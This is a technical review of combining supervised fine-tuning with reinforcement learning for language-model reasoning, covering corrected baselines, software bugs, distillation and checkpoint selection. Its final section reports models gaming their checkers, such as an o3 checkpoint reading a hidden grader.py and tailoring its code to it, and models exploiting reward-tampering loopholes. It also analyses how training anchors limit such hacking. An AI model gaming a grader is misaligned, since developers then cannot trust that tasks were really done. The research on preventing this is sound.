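Developers would like to identify a good starting point for RL without running it from every checkpoint. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by training hundreds of models with different demonstrations and amounts of SFT, then running GRPO on mathematics problems. The work took more than a million GPU hours.

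The best model after SFT was often not the best after RL. Training Mistral-NeMo-12B on only the shortest demonstrations raised its SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but led to a significantly lower score after RL. SFT substantially improved Qwen3-4B at first, but more passes of SFT left it worse after RL. But one pass over a large dataset was usually worse than two passes over half of it, both before and after RL.

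Kang and colleagues propose two other measures. One is generalisation loss, the ordinary SFT loss on held-out demonstrations. It rises when the model overfits, often while accuracy is still improving. The other is pass@64, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts, which should indicate how many correct answers GRPO will have a chance to reinforce.

The table shows the rank correlation between each measure before RL and accuracy after RL. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the models in the same order.

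| Measure before RL | Amount of SFT, Llama3-8B | Amount of SFT, Mistral-12B | Choice of data, Llama3-8B | Choice of data, Mistral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Generalisation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Generalisation loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different kinds of demonstrations, because it also depends on how closely the held-out examples resemble each training set. The researchers recommend first ruling out checkpoints with both low accuracy and high generalisation loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

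Ranking the models by accuracy alone still worked fairly well, so a high SFT score is an imperfect guide but still has some use. The correlations cover only mathematics and GRPO. They also use each model's best result from several RL runs and checkpoints, which favours models whose results vary more.

Pass@64 was less informative in Aphale and Liu's experiment, where every Qwen checkpoint scored between 89.7 and 93.2 per cent before RL. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists generalisation loss, pass@k and entropy as ways to choose a checkpoint. The evidence so far supports using them together, and none has a threshold known to work for every model.

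### Changing the SFT loss to prepare for RL

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether improvements to the SFT loss survive the RL stage. They compared 19 models on logic puzzles, using many different SFT losses followed by the same RL. The ranking changed considerably after RL, and pass@k at large k did not always predict the new order. One loss, which trained the model only on tokens to which it already assigned high probability, gave Qwen3-1.7B its best score before RL and its worst after.

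*PriFT* (2026) reports a similar problem with DFT, a method that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. DFT produced a stronger model than ordinary SFT, but RL then improved that model less. Both losses concentrate on what the model already tends to write, which can raise its score without teaching it much that RL can build on.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the changed rankings to the difference between the demonstrations and the text the model will write during RL. Suppose a demonstration begins with a step the model is already likely to write and continues with steps it would almost never write. Ordinary SFT makes the first step more likely. During RL, the model writes that step but then continues with different ones, which may not lead to a solution.

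Their method, PEAR, therefore weights the loss on each token by how plausible the model finds the rest of the demonstration:

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_b(y_j\mid x, y_{<j})}.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the model that wrote the demonstration, $T$ is the demonstration's length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is 0.999. A long product of ratios can become extremely large or small, so PEAR limits the logarithm of each ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3.

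If the model assigns every later token half the probability that $\pi_b$ did, each logarithm is −0.69, which PEAR limits to −0.08. A token followed by 10 others then gets a weight of 0.44, and one followed by 100 gets 0.0003. The model therefore learns little except the ending from a long demonstration that it gives low probability throughout.

Replacing ordinary SFT with PEAR raised average mathematics accuracy after the same RL stage from 39 to 43 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 35 to 41 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Weighting each token by its own ratio, ignoring the tokens after it, gave only 38 and 30 per cent, which supports the idea that the continuation matters.

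The largest improvement, from 14 to 39 per cent, was for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning. On MATH-500, this model scored 36 per cent after ordinary SFT and RL, and 72 per cent with PEAR. DeepSeek reported 83.9 per cent when it released the model. The test settings may differ, but much of PEAR's gain here probably comes from limiting the damage from an SFT stage that the model did not need.

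PEAR requires the token probabilities of the model that wrote the demonstrations, which developers of closed models often do not provide. On logic puzzles, probabilities from a related open model worked nearly as well. PEAR gives less weight to demonstrations far from the behaviour of the model being trained, and the results of *RL's Razor* suggest that this should reduce forgetting. PEAR's main experiments measure accuracy after RL, so they do not test this.

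### When to protect the old policy

Stopping SFT earlier and reweighting its loss both leave the demonstrations out of RL. Researchers in robotics and control who train a policy on recorded data and then improve it online also have to choose whether to keep using the old data. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice depends on whether the recorded data or the policy trained on it performs better.

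They describe an online run with an identity:

$$\text{best performance} = \underbrace{\max\left(J_{\text{policy}}, J_{\text{data}}\right)}_{\text{starting level}} + \underbrace{\left(\text{lowest} - \text{starting level}\right)}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{\left(\text{best} - \text{lowest}\right)}_{\text{plasticity}}.$$

Here $J_{\text{policy}}$ is the policy's average reward before online training, and $J_{\text{data}}$ is the average reward in the recorded data. Suppose the policy earns 60 and the data 40. If the policy falls to 50 during training and then reaches 80, stability is −10 and plasticity is 30. This definition counts recovery as plasticity, so a policy that collapsed to 0 and returned to 60 would have a plasticity of 60 without having improved. Liu and colleagues define plasticity as the gain from RL, which would be zero in this case.

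Li and colleagues tested their advice in 63 combinations of task, dataset and first-stage method:

| Before online training | Advice | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Policy clearly better than the data | Protect the policy | 24 of 32 |
| About equal | Either should work | 2 of 8 |
| Policy clearly worse than the data | Keep training on the data | 19 of 23 |

The opposite of the prediction happened in only three cases. To protect the policy, the researchers either let it collect new data before changing its weights or penalised actions outside the data it had collected. Where the policy was stronger than the data, the penalty worked better in only 5 of 32 cases, when the policy was already close to the best possible. In the other cases it prevented useful improvement. Where the policy was weaker than the data, resetting its weights to random values and replaying the old data beat replay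 alone in 13 of 23 cases. A poor first stage can therefore leave a policy less able to learn than a new one.

All of this evidence comes from simulated control tasks, such as walking, moving through mazes and handling objects, and none from language models. Applied directly to reasoning models, the framework would usually favour joint training, because the data is a stronger source than the SFT model. Demonstrations that have passed an answer check are nearly all correct, while the SFT model still makes many mistakes.

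The advice may not transfer to language models. The control methods train a second network to predict future reward. In an example with a weak policy, that network's predictions for the old data became wildly wrong when training no longer included that data. GRPO has no such network, so it cannot fail this way. Also, resetting a language model to random weights would erase its pretraining, so the closest practical equivalent is to return to the base model, as DeepSeek did before R1's large SFT stage.

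The framework suggests that demonstrations during RL should help a language model most when the model is much weaker than the demonstrations. UFT's results are consistent with this: its hints nearly tripled the average score of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but did not help the 3-billion-parameter version. Two models are too few to establish the pattern, and the larger one may have learned more from RL alone for other reasons.

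## The corrected baselines and the comparisons that followed, April to November 2026

The case for joint training depends on how well its advocates ran the sequential pipeline they compared it with. In April 2026, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues), a study led from ETH Zürich, reported that software bugs had weakened the SFT baselines in several of the best-known papers on joint training. When the researchers fixed the bugs and reran the sequential pipeline, it was more accurate in mathematics than all five joint methods they compared it with.

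### Two bugs in the SFT code

The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many GPUs. To save memory, a trainer splits each batch of examples into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients together and updates the weights once. It can save more memory by keeping the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU. With that setting, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimiser. If a batch had four micro-batches, the other three had no effect on the weights. Three passes through the demonstrations would then train the model on only about as much text as three-quarters of a pass.

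DeepSpeed gave no warning when this happened. The bug entered the library in September 2024, and its maintainers have since accepted a fix from Limozin and colleagues.

The smaller bug was in how programs averaged the loss. Suppose one micro-batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1.0. The average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.1. The faulty code instead averaged the two micro-batch averages, which gives 1.5, so each token in the short micro-batch counted nine times as much as a token in the long one. The same error arose when several GPUs each averaged their own share of a batch. The method came from pretraining code, where developers pack text so that every micro-batch has the same number of tokens and both calculations agree.

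These bugs mostly affected the SFT baselines. LUFFY's SFT baseline was trained with OpenRLHF, a framework that had the averaging bug and used DeepSpeed. LUFFY itself and the other joint methods were trained with verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug could not affect them. The averaging bug was less confined to the baselines, because early versions of verl had it too.

Prefix-RFT's paper took its baseline scores from LUFFY's, so those scores have the same problem. The evidence is less direct for two other methods. ReLIFT's developers ran SFT in LLaMA-Factory, which the optimiser bug affects in some configurations, but they have not released their configuration. HPT's paper does not describe its SFT settings.

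To measure how much the bugs lowered accuracy, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT in OpenRLHF, fixing one bug at a time. They ran each version three times and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

| SFT code | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

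The repaired code matched verl, whose developers had written their SFT code independently, so another large error was unlikely to remain in only one of them.

SRFT's SFT baseline had a different weakness. It used a learning rate one-tenth of LUFFY's and a batch twice as large. In verl, those settings gave an average of 48.3 per cent, while LUFFY's gave 53.8. SRFT's reported scores average 55.9 on the same benchmarks, which is 6.2 points above the SFT baseline in its own paper but only 2.1 above the verl baseline with LUFFY's settings.

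### The corrected comparison

For the full comparison, the researchers used the dataset that LUFFY and its successors share, about 46,000 mathematics problems with correct DeepSeek-R1 traces. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the traces for three passes and then ran 500 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, sampling 8 rollouts per problem. They repeated the whole pipeline three times with different random seeds. They also reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each in verl, with the averaging bug fixed, and took the other joint methods' scores from their papers.

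The mathematics column in this table averages six benchmarks. The other column averages ARC-Challenge, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which cover science and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | Other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT, reported | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT, reported | 52.7 | 59.0 |
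| Prefix-RFT, reported | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY, reported | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 |

SFT alone beat the reported mathematics averages of LUFFY and Prefix-RFT. With RL added, the sequential pipeline scored 3.8 points higher than SRFT, the best joint method. The papers on LUFFY and Prefix-RFT had reported a score of 48.2 for the pipeline, 8.8 points below the corrected score. The bugs probably account for most but not all of that difference, since together they lowered the SFT score by 5.7 points on a similar set of tests.

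The rerun of LUFFY scored 3.8 points below its published result, so the new implementation may not have been as good as the original. The pipeline still scored 6.9 points above the published result. ReLIFT's paper omits one of the six benchmarks. On the other five, its reported scores average 52.3, compared with 59.6 for the pipeline. Joint methods still had the highest score on two tests, SRFT on AMC and HPT on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems.

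SRFT also led outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9. Most of this lead comes from GPQA Diamond, where it scored 46.4 and the pipeline 40.6, a difference of about 11 of the benchmark's 198 questions. Limozin and colleagues did not rerun SRFT, and other papers had already reported very different scores for it and for its starting model. SRFT's lead is the main exception to their result, but another group would need to reproduce it.

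The difference was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with less mathematics in its pretraining. Over five benchmarks, the pipeline averaged 43.7 per cent, SFT alone 33.9, and the best joint method, HPT, 21.5. The prompt may explain some of this gap. The developers of the joint methods had given Llama a simplified prompt because they found that it could not follow the full one, but after a sound SFT stage it followed the full prompt easily. But the prompt cannot explain the whole gap, because LUFFY and ReLIFT averaged only 14.4 and 15.6 in the new runs.

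Limozin and colleagues attribute the pipeline's advantage to the model's success rate when RL begins. After SFT, Llama earned about 60 per cent of the available reward at the first RL step, so most groups of rollouts could contain correct answers. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30 per cent in 500 steps. Qwen started above 80 per cent after SFT, which neither joint method reached. On this account, a joint method has to teach the model to solve the problems while the model still produces few correct answers for RL to reward.

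The amount of imitation could also explain much of the difference. Three passes through the data show the model about 138,000 demonstrations, each at full weight. ReLIFT's rerun used about 8,800. LUFFY's used 64,000, but its loss gives most demonstration tokens far less weight than SFT does. The experiment changed both the order of training and the amount of imitation, so it cannot show how a joint method would perform if it imitated as much as the pipeline. HPT, which did best among the joint methods on Llama, is also the one that spends most of its early updates on SFT when a model fails most problems.

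### How much computation each method used

Limozin and colleagues estimate training compute from the number of tokens a method processes. They count six floating-point operations per parameter per token for training on a demonstration, and eight for sampling a rollout and then training on it.

| Method | Operations (× 10¹⁹) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 3.6 | 55.6 |
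| LUFFY | 6.7 | 46.3 |
| ReLIFT | 8.8 | 48.8 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | about 14.5 | 57.0 |

Their paper does not give a figure for the 500-step pipeline. The last row extends their calculation for the 50-step version, assuming the same average answer length of 4,200 tokens. At that length, the pipeline with the highest score used more than twice as much computation as LUFFY.

The 50-step run is therefore the fairer comparison. It used a learning rate five times higher and lost only 1.4 points in mathematics. Two-thirds of its computation went into SFT, which is computationally light because the model doesn't have to generate text. The run used less compute than either joint method, and its accuracy was higher than the published accuracy of both.

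### Joint training after a sound SFT stage

The corrected study trained one 7-billion-parameter model and one 8-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, so it doesn't show what would happen with code or much larger models. It also did not audit every joint method. It lists CHORD, UFT and SuperRL among those whose SFT baselines may need checking, but gives no evidence that the bugs affected them.

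The paper also does not settle the argument about forgetting, because it reports no scores for Qwen before training, and without them a reader cannot tell which abilities SFT or RL removed. The SFT model scored 24.6 per cent on GPQA, about the level of guessing, and RL raised this to 40.6. The answer format may have been part of the problem, as with other scores this low. The earlier evidence that BRIDGE preserved coding and science scores better than a sequential run remains, although Limozin and colleagues did not examine that comparison.

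They also point out that a joint stage might still help if it starts from a properly trained SFT model. None of the five methods had been tested this way, because they were meant to replace the two-stage pipeline.

In August, *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to teach Qwen3-4B new facts. One benchmark, BLANK, contains documents about subjects almost absent from the model's prior knowledge. The other, COUNTER, contains rewritten encyclopedia pages that contradict that knowledge, for example by changing a video game's developer or release date. The tests include questions that require direct recall, combining several facts, or drawing an inference.

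Their method first runs SFT on short questions and answers that the model extracts from each document. The model then writes more varied questions and reference answers while it can see the document. In the final stage, it answers these questions without the document, and a group consists of eight rollouts and the reference answer. The rollouts go through the usual GRPO loss. For the reference answer $y^\star$ to question $x$, training maximises

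$$A^\star \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x),$$

where $A^\star$ is the reference answer's reward minus the group's mean reward. This is the SFT objective multiplied by an advantage. Suppose the reference answer earns the maximum reward of 2 and all eight rollouts earn 0.5 for using the right format. The mean is 0.67 and $A^\star$ is 1.33. As in LUFFY, imitation stops once every rollout earns the full reward. Unlike LUFFY's loss, this one does not reduce the weight of tokens that the model finds unlikely, which matters when a fact is entirely new.

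They compared four versions of the final stage, all starting from the same SFT model. The last column shows how often the old belief appeared in at least one of five answers, so lower is better.

| Final stage | BLANK (%) | COUNTER (%) | Old belief returns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More SFT | 14.1 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 1.8 | 14.2 | 24.9 |
| LUFFY | 20.4 | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| The new method | 35.1 | 43.7 | 24.1 |

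After a final stage of ordinary RL, the model answered fewer BLANK questions correctly than before any training, when it got 4.3 per cent right. When the model rarely recalls a fact, GRPO has few correct rollouts to reinforce, but its updates can still change how the model answers. Hou and colleagues do not report the result after the first SFT stage alone, so how much the score fell during RL is unknown.

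The new method's gain over SFT came from the harder questions. The strongest SFT-based alternative recalled single facts slightly better, scoring 54.5 per cent on BLANK against the new method's 52.5, but it answered only 7.1 per cent of the inference questions correctly, compared with 31.7 per cent for the new method. Training the SFT-based alternatives for up to 50 passes did not close the gap on COUNTER. The advantage was much smaller on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the new method averaged 30.5 per cent on COUNTER, compared with 27.2 for the same alternative.

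These results are compatible with the findings in mathematics, where SFT left the model able to solve most training problems, so RL had many successes to learn from. Here, the model still had few successes after SFT, and adding reference answers to RL helped. Hou and colleagues tested only a single round of new facts and name forgetting over repeated rounds as an open question.

### Keeping the SFT model in the loop

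A second result from 2026 supports the claim that RL can lose what SFT taught, though less directly. Gan and Zhu (2026), in *LAPO*, keep a frozen SFT model beside the one they train with RL. At every token they average the two models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

$$z_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,z_\theta + \alpha\,z_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The trained model starts from the weights before SFT, and rollouts are sampled from a mixture of it and the SFT model. Because the mixture averages the two models' logits, a very low probability from either model is enough to make a token unlikely. For example, in a choice between two tokens, if the trained model gives one a probability of 0.5 and the SFT model gives it 0.0001, the mixture with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives it about 0.01. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.25.

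Gan and Zhu compared the mixture with GRPO started from the SFT model, using Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The mixture was 7 to 15 points more accurate on a mathematics benchmark and 2 to 5 points more accurate on two others. It also beat GRPO when they removed the KL penalty. They conclude that a model started from SFT drifts away during RL and forgets what it learned in the SFT stage.

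They infer the forgetting from final accuracy rather than measuring it. The mixture also uses two networks to write each answer, which is an advantage unrelated to forgetting. Replacing the SFT model with the model before SFT lowered accuracy, so the demonstrations seem to contribute something. Much of that contribution may be formatting, because an answer counted as correct only in the required format, and the SFT model followed the format more often than the RL-trained model in eight of nine comparisons.

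In LAPO, SFT finishes before RL begins, and the demonstrations influence RL only through the frozen model, so LAPO is also not quite a joint method like LUFFY or SRFT. If Gan and Zhu are right about the drift, a developer could correct it by preserving the result of SFT, without continuing to train on demonstrations.

### A teacher that scores the model's own answers

During 2026 the debate over joint and sequential training extended to on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The student trains on its own output, as in RL, but receives a signal for every token, as in SFT.

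Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by an American AI company, describes a simple version. Each token $y_t$ gets the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t),$$

where both probabilities take the question and the student's earlier tokens into account. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is 0.59. On average, this minimises the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher.

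On-policy distillation can take much less compute than RL. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers, who started with a model that scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800. The 1,800 hours do not include the compute used to produce the teacher.

A developer who has both a teacher and an answer checker can use them together or one after the other. *KDRL* (2025) uses them together, maximising reward and minimising the reverse KL divergence to the teacher in one objective. Its argument closely resembles the earlier case for joint training, with distillation in place of SFT. In September 2026, *Sequential Beats Joint* instead found that distillation followed by RL gave higher accuracy than the joint combinations it tested.

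A month later, Chen and Pang (2026) repeated that comparison in *Residual Advantage* and added their own joint method. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, using REINFORCE++, an RL algorithm that resembles GRPO but compares each answer with the whole batch instead of with other answers to the same question. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks and three runs.

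| Training | Accuracy (%) | Solved in 8 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 25.67 | 39.44 |
| Distillation alone | 27.45 | 41.30 |
| RL with a distillation loss added | 26.14 | 39.94 |
| Distillation, then RL | 28.39 | 43.61 |
| Residual Advantage | 29.25 | 45.20 |

Training on the sum of the two losses worked worse than distillation alone, and three different weights for the distillation loss gave similar results. Running the two stages in order worked better than either stage alone. This agrees with *Sequential Beats Joint*, but Chen and Pang's own joint method outperformed the sequential one.

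Residual Advantage starts from the difference between the teacher's and the student's probability for each token. Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The differences are −0.3, 0.3 and 0, and their average under the student's probabilities is −0.06. Subtracting that average gives the tokens advantages of −0.24, 0.36 and 0.06. Advantages computed this way always lie between −0.5 and 2, whereas the log-ratio can fall without limit as the teacher's probability for a token approaches zero.

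The method then combines the teacher's advantage at each token, $A_t^d$, with the advantage from the answer checker, $A^V$:

$$A_t = A^V + \lambda\left(A_t^d - \bar A^d\right),$$

where $\bar A^d$ is the average of the teacher's advantages over the answer and $\lambda$ is 10. The second term averages zero, so the teacher cannot change an answer's overall advantage. If the checker gives an answer an advantage of 1 and the teacher's four token advantages are 0.05, 0.01, −0.03 and 0.01, the final values are 1.4, 1, 0.6 and 1.

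This result is good evidence against a general rule that training in stages is better. Both approaches processed the same number of student answers, and the least accurate of the three Residual Advantage runs beat the best sequential run. But the gap is less than one point on a single small model, and the sequential run was ahead on AIME 2025. Chen and Pang tuned the weight of their own method but tried only one division of the budget for sequential training, half for each stage. Their method also beat the sequential run with the other two weights they tested.

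Ye, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in the other direction in *OPDSearch+*, which studied question answering with a search engine. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using a 14-billion-parameter teacher. Across seven benchmarks, the model answered 44.0 per cent of questions correctly after distillation followed by RL, compared with 36.6 per cent after training on both signals together. Their joint version may share the weakness of the simple sum in Chen and Pang's experiment, so it does not show how a more careful combination would perform.

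### Why distillation before RL might help

The sequential result may arise because distillation enables the student to solve new problems, which RL then teaches it to solve more reliably. The evidence is mixed. With 512 attempts per problem, Chen and Pang's distilled model solved 10.2 percentage points more of the problems than the untrained model. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found no such expansion. On three years of AIME problems, the original student solved 73 at least once, while the students distilled from two different teachers solved 65 and 63.

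Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, also found that the number of solvable problems does not explain the benefit. They prepared Qwen3-8B in different ways and ran the same RL on each version. The table shows average scores on eight text benchmarks. Its last column shows the share of a separate set of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts before RL.

| Preparation | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | Solved in 64 attempts (%) |
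|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 | 80.4 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 37.8 | 47.5 | – |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 80.0 |

Distillation barely changed accuracy or coverage before RL, but after RL the distilled model finished 7.3 points above the model that had no preparation. Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation brought the student's whole distribution closer to the teacher's while leaving it varied enough for RL to improve. Before RL, the distilled model's entropy on words associated with reasoning was 1.05, compared with 0.24 for the SFT model. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that low entropy after SFT can precede weak RL results, but Dong and colleagues did not vary entropy separately to test whether it was the cause.

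A second experiment with a model that processes images gives some evidence about retained abilities. SFT lowered the model's average on twenty benchmarks from 58.8 to 52.9 per cent, while on-policy distillation raised it to 60.7. RL after SFT raised the average to 61.3, slightly below the 61.7 from RL alone.

The direction of the KL divergence also affected the results. The model distilled with reverse KL scored higher immediately after distillation, at 60.7 per cent against 60.2 for forward KL, but the forward KL model scored higher after RL, at 64.9 per cent against 63.0.

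On-policy distillation may not always protect old abilities as well as RL does. *Denser ≠ Better* studied a version in which the model acts as its own teacher. Models trained this way on one task after another forgot more than models trained with GRPO, and sometimes collapsed. The likely reason is that a training signal at every token moved the model further from its starting point.

### When SFT harms a model that can already reason

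In Dong and colleagues' text experiment, SFT followed by RL did worse than RL alone, which seems to contradict the corrected mathematics results. The starting models may explain the difference. Limozin and colleagues started from pretrained models that needed SFT to reach a high success rate. Dong and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which had already gone through post-training, so it had less to learn from another round of SFT and more existing behaviour that the training could disrupt.

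In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues at Huawei (2025) had found a similar pattern in a model that answers questions about images. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. They tried several ways of combining SFT on long reasoning traces with RL and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Training | Average (%) |
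|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3 |
| SFT | 51.4 |
| RL | 55.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 51.4 |
| Alternating SFT and RL | 53.6 |
| RL with demonstration hints that fade out | 54.9 |
| SFT on answers from both the SFT and RL models | 54.0 |
| Averaging the SFT and RL models' weights | 54.3 |

No combination of SFT and RL beat RL alone, and the standard pipeline did worst. Training with fading hints, an idea similar to UFT, came within 0.2 points of RL alone. The joint methods thus limited the harm from SFT but, on average, added nothing to RL.

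SFT had improved accuracy on the hardest questions and reduced it on the easiest, where the model wrote unnecessarily long chains of reasoning. Its answers became more than ten times as long. Shortening SFT to one pass before RL did not solve the problem. A method that preserves short answers has an advantage on benchmarks with many easy questions about what a picture shows, so the ranking might differ on a test with only hard problems.

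The software bugs also complicate this study, because Chen and colleagues ran SFT in LLaMA-Factory, which had the averaging bug. The more damaging optimiser bug would have affected their runs only if they kept the optimiser in main memory, and they do not report whether they did in their description of the training settings. A correct rerun might raise the score for SFT followed by RL, but that score would have to rise by nearly four points to match RL alone.

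### When demonstrations leave little for RL to add

The choice between joint and sequential training matters less if SFT produces nearly all of the improvement. Sagtani and Garg (2026) measured SFT's share of the improvement in November, in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They created 1,877 tasks in which a model diagnoses a fault in an AI training run from its settings and logs. A program gives partial credit for each correct part of the answer. They committed to their main tests in writing before the final experiment.

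Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 30.9 out of 100 on the hard tasks before training. SFT on 1,200 perfect demonstrations raised this to 82.8, and 60 steps of GRPO then brought it to 83.0. On the two task types chosen for the main test, RL added 0.22 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.51. On tasks with unfamiliar wording and settings, it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. GRPO without SFT reached only 32.5 on the hard tasks.

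They propose that the remaining mistakes were too consistent for GRPO to correct. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model had not mastered, three sampled answers all received the same score. GRPO cannot learn from identical scores, even when they give partial credit. By contrast, in the corrected comparison of mathematics models, RL after SFT added 4.8 points to Qwen's average and 9.8 to Llama's, which suggests that their remaining errors varied enough for RL to learn from them.

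The effect may also be small because there was little RL, only one run on one 3-billion-parameter model at a low learning rate. The demonstrations came from the same program that generated the tasks, so they were always correct and in the right format. With fewer or less reliable demonstrations, there would probably be more room for RL to improve the model.

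## Whether joint training prevents reward hacking, 2025 and 2026

Advocates also claim that joint training makes reward hacking less likely. They argue that a model that keeps training on honest solutions should be slower to switch to answers that merely score well. This is somewhat plausible, but few experiments have tested it, most of them indirectly.

### Passing the check without doing the task

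A checker examines only part of what a developer wants. A test suite, for example, runs a program on a limited set of inputs, so a model can pass by writing the expected outputs into the code. Models sometimes look for the checker itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model that had a hidden file called grader.py in its workspace. The file checked for a particular way of parsing strings, so the model added that code to its program, although the task did not require it.

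In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers built loopholes into four training environments. One environment let the model tamper with its reward, and another relied on the model's evaluation of its own work. Models trained with RL in these environments often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### The anchoring argument

Demonstrations might limit reward hacking by keeping some probability on honest answers. Suppose a model can answer a question honestly for a reward of 0.6 or use a hack for a reward of 1.0. If $p$ is the probability of the honest answer, the expected reward is $0.6p + (1-p)$. This is highest when $p$ is zero, so RL on this reward alone eventually drives $p$ toward zero.

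Joint training can add 0.1 times the log-probability of an honest demonstration. It then maximises

$$0.6p + (1-p) + 0.1\ln p.$$

The slope is $-0.4 + 0.1/p$, which is zero at $p = 0.25$. The model still hacks three times out of four.

In sequential training, the KL penalty anchors the model to the SFT model instead. If the SFT model is 99 per cent honest and $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward-tilted distribution multiplies the 99 to 1 odds of honesty by $e^{(0.6-1.0)/0.1}$, or 0.018. The new odds are 1.81 to 1, so the model answers honestly 64 per cent of the time.

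Both anchors limit hacking and neither removes it. The sequential result looks better here, but the two coefficients multiply different quantities, so setting both to 0.1 does not make the anchors equally strong. Small changes to the example reverse the order:

| Setting | Honest answers, joint (%) | Honest answers, SFT then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25 | 64 |
| Both coefficients 0.2 | 50 | 93 |
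| Both coefficients 0.05 | 12.5 | 3 |
| Honest answer earns only 0.2 | 12.5 | 3 |
| SFT model only 90% honest | 25 | 14 |

The demonstration term's one advantage is that its penalty grows without limit as the probability of the honest answer approaches zero. In this example, the KL penalty is at most 0.1 × ln(100), or 0.46, which it reaches when the model moves entirely to the hack. That exceeds the 0.4 the model gains in reward, but not the 0.8 it would gain if the honest answer earned only 0.2.

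The KL penalty, however, applies to every prompt used in RL, while a demonstration term acts directly only on prompts that have demonstrations. Any effect on other prompts depends on how the model generalises. InstructGPT's training mixed pretraining text into RL and still needed a KL penalty to stop the model over-optimising its reward model.

### When a successful hack turns off the anchor

The joint objective in the example gives the demonstration a fixed weight. Many published methods instead reduce the weight on imitation when the model earns reward, and their formulas imply that reward earned by hacking can remove the protection imitation provides.

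ReLIFT, SuperRL and HPT's version for Qwen models use a demonstration only when every rollout for a prompt fails. A successful hack passes the checker, so one in the group stops new imitation on that prompt. In LUFFY, the demonstration's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the group, which includes the demonstration. If the demonstration earns 0.6 and all seven rollouts hack for 1.0, the average is 0.95 and the demonstration's advantage is −0.35, so training makes the honest answer less likely. If the demonstration also earns 1.0, its advantage is zero and it has no effect.

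CHORD-μ keeps a small imitation weight of 0.05 to the end of training, so the demonstrations continue to influence the model. CHORD-φ multiplies the imitation weight by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the demonstration token, so the weight shrinks as the demonstration becomes unlikely. If the honest answer is treated as a single token, CHORD-φ's imitation term is too weak to balance the hack's extra reward at any value of $p$.

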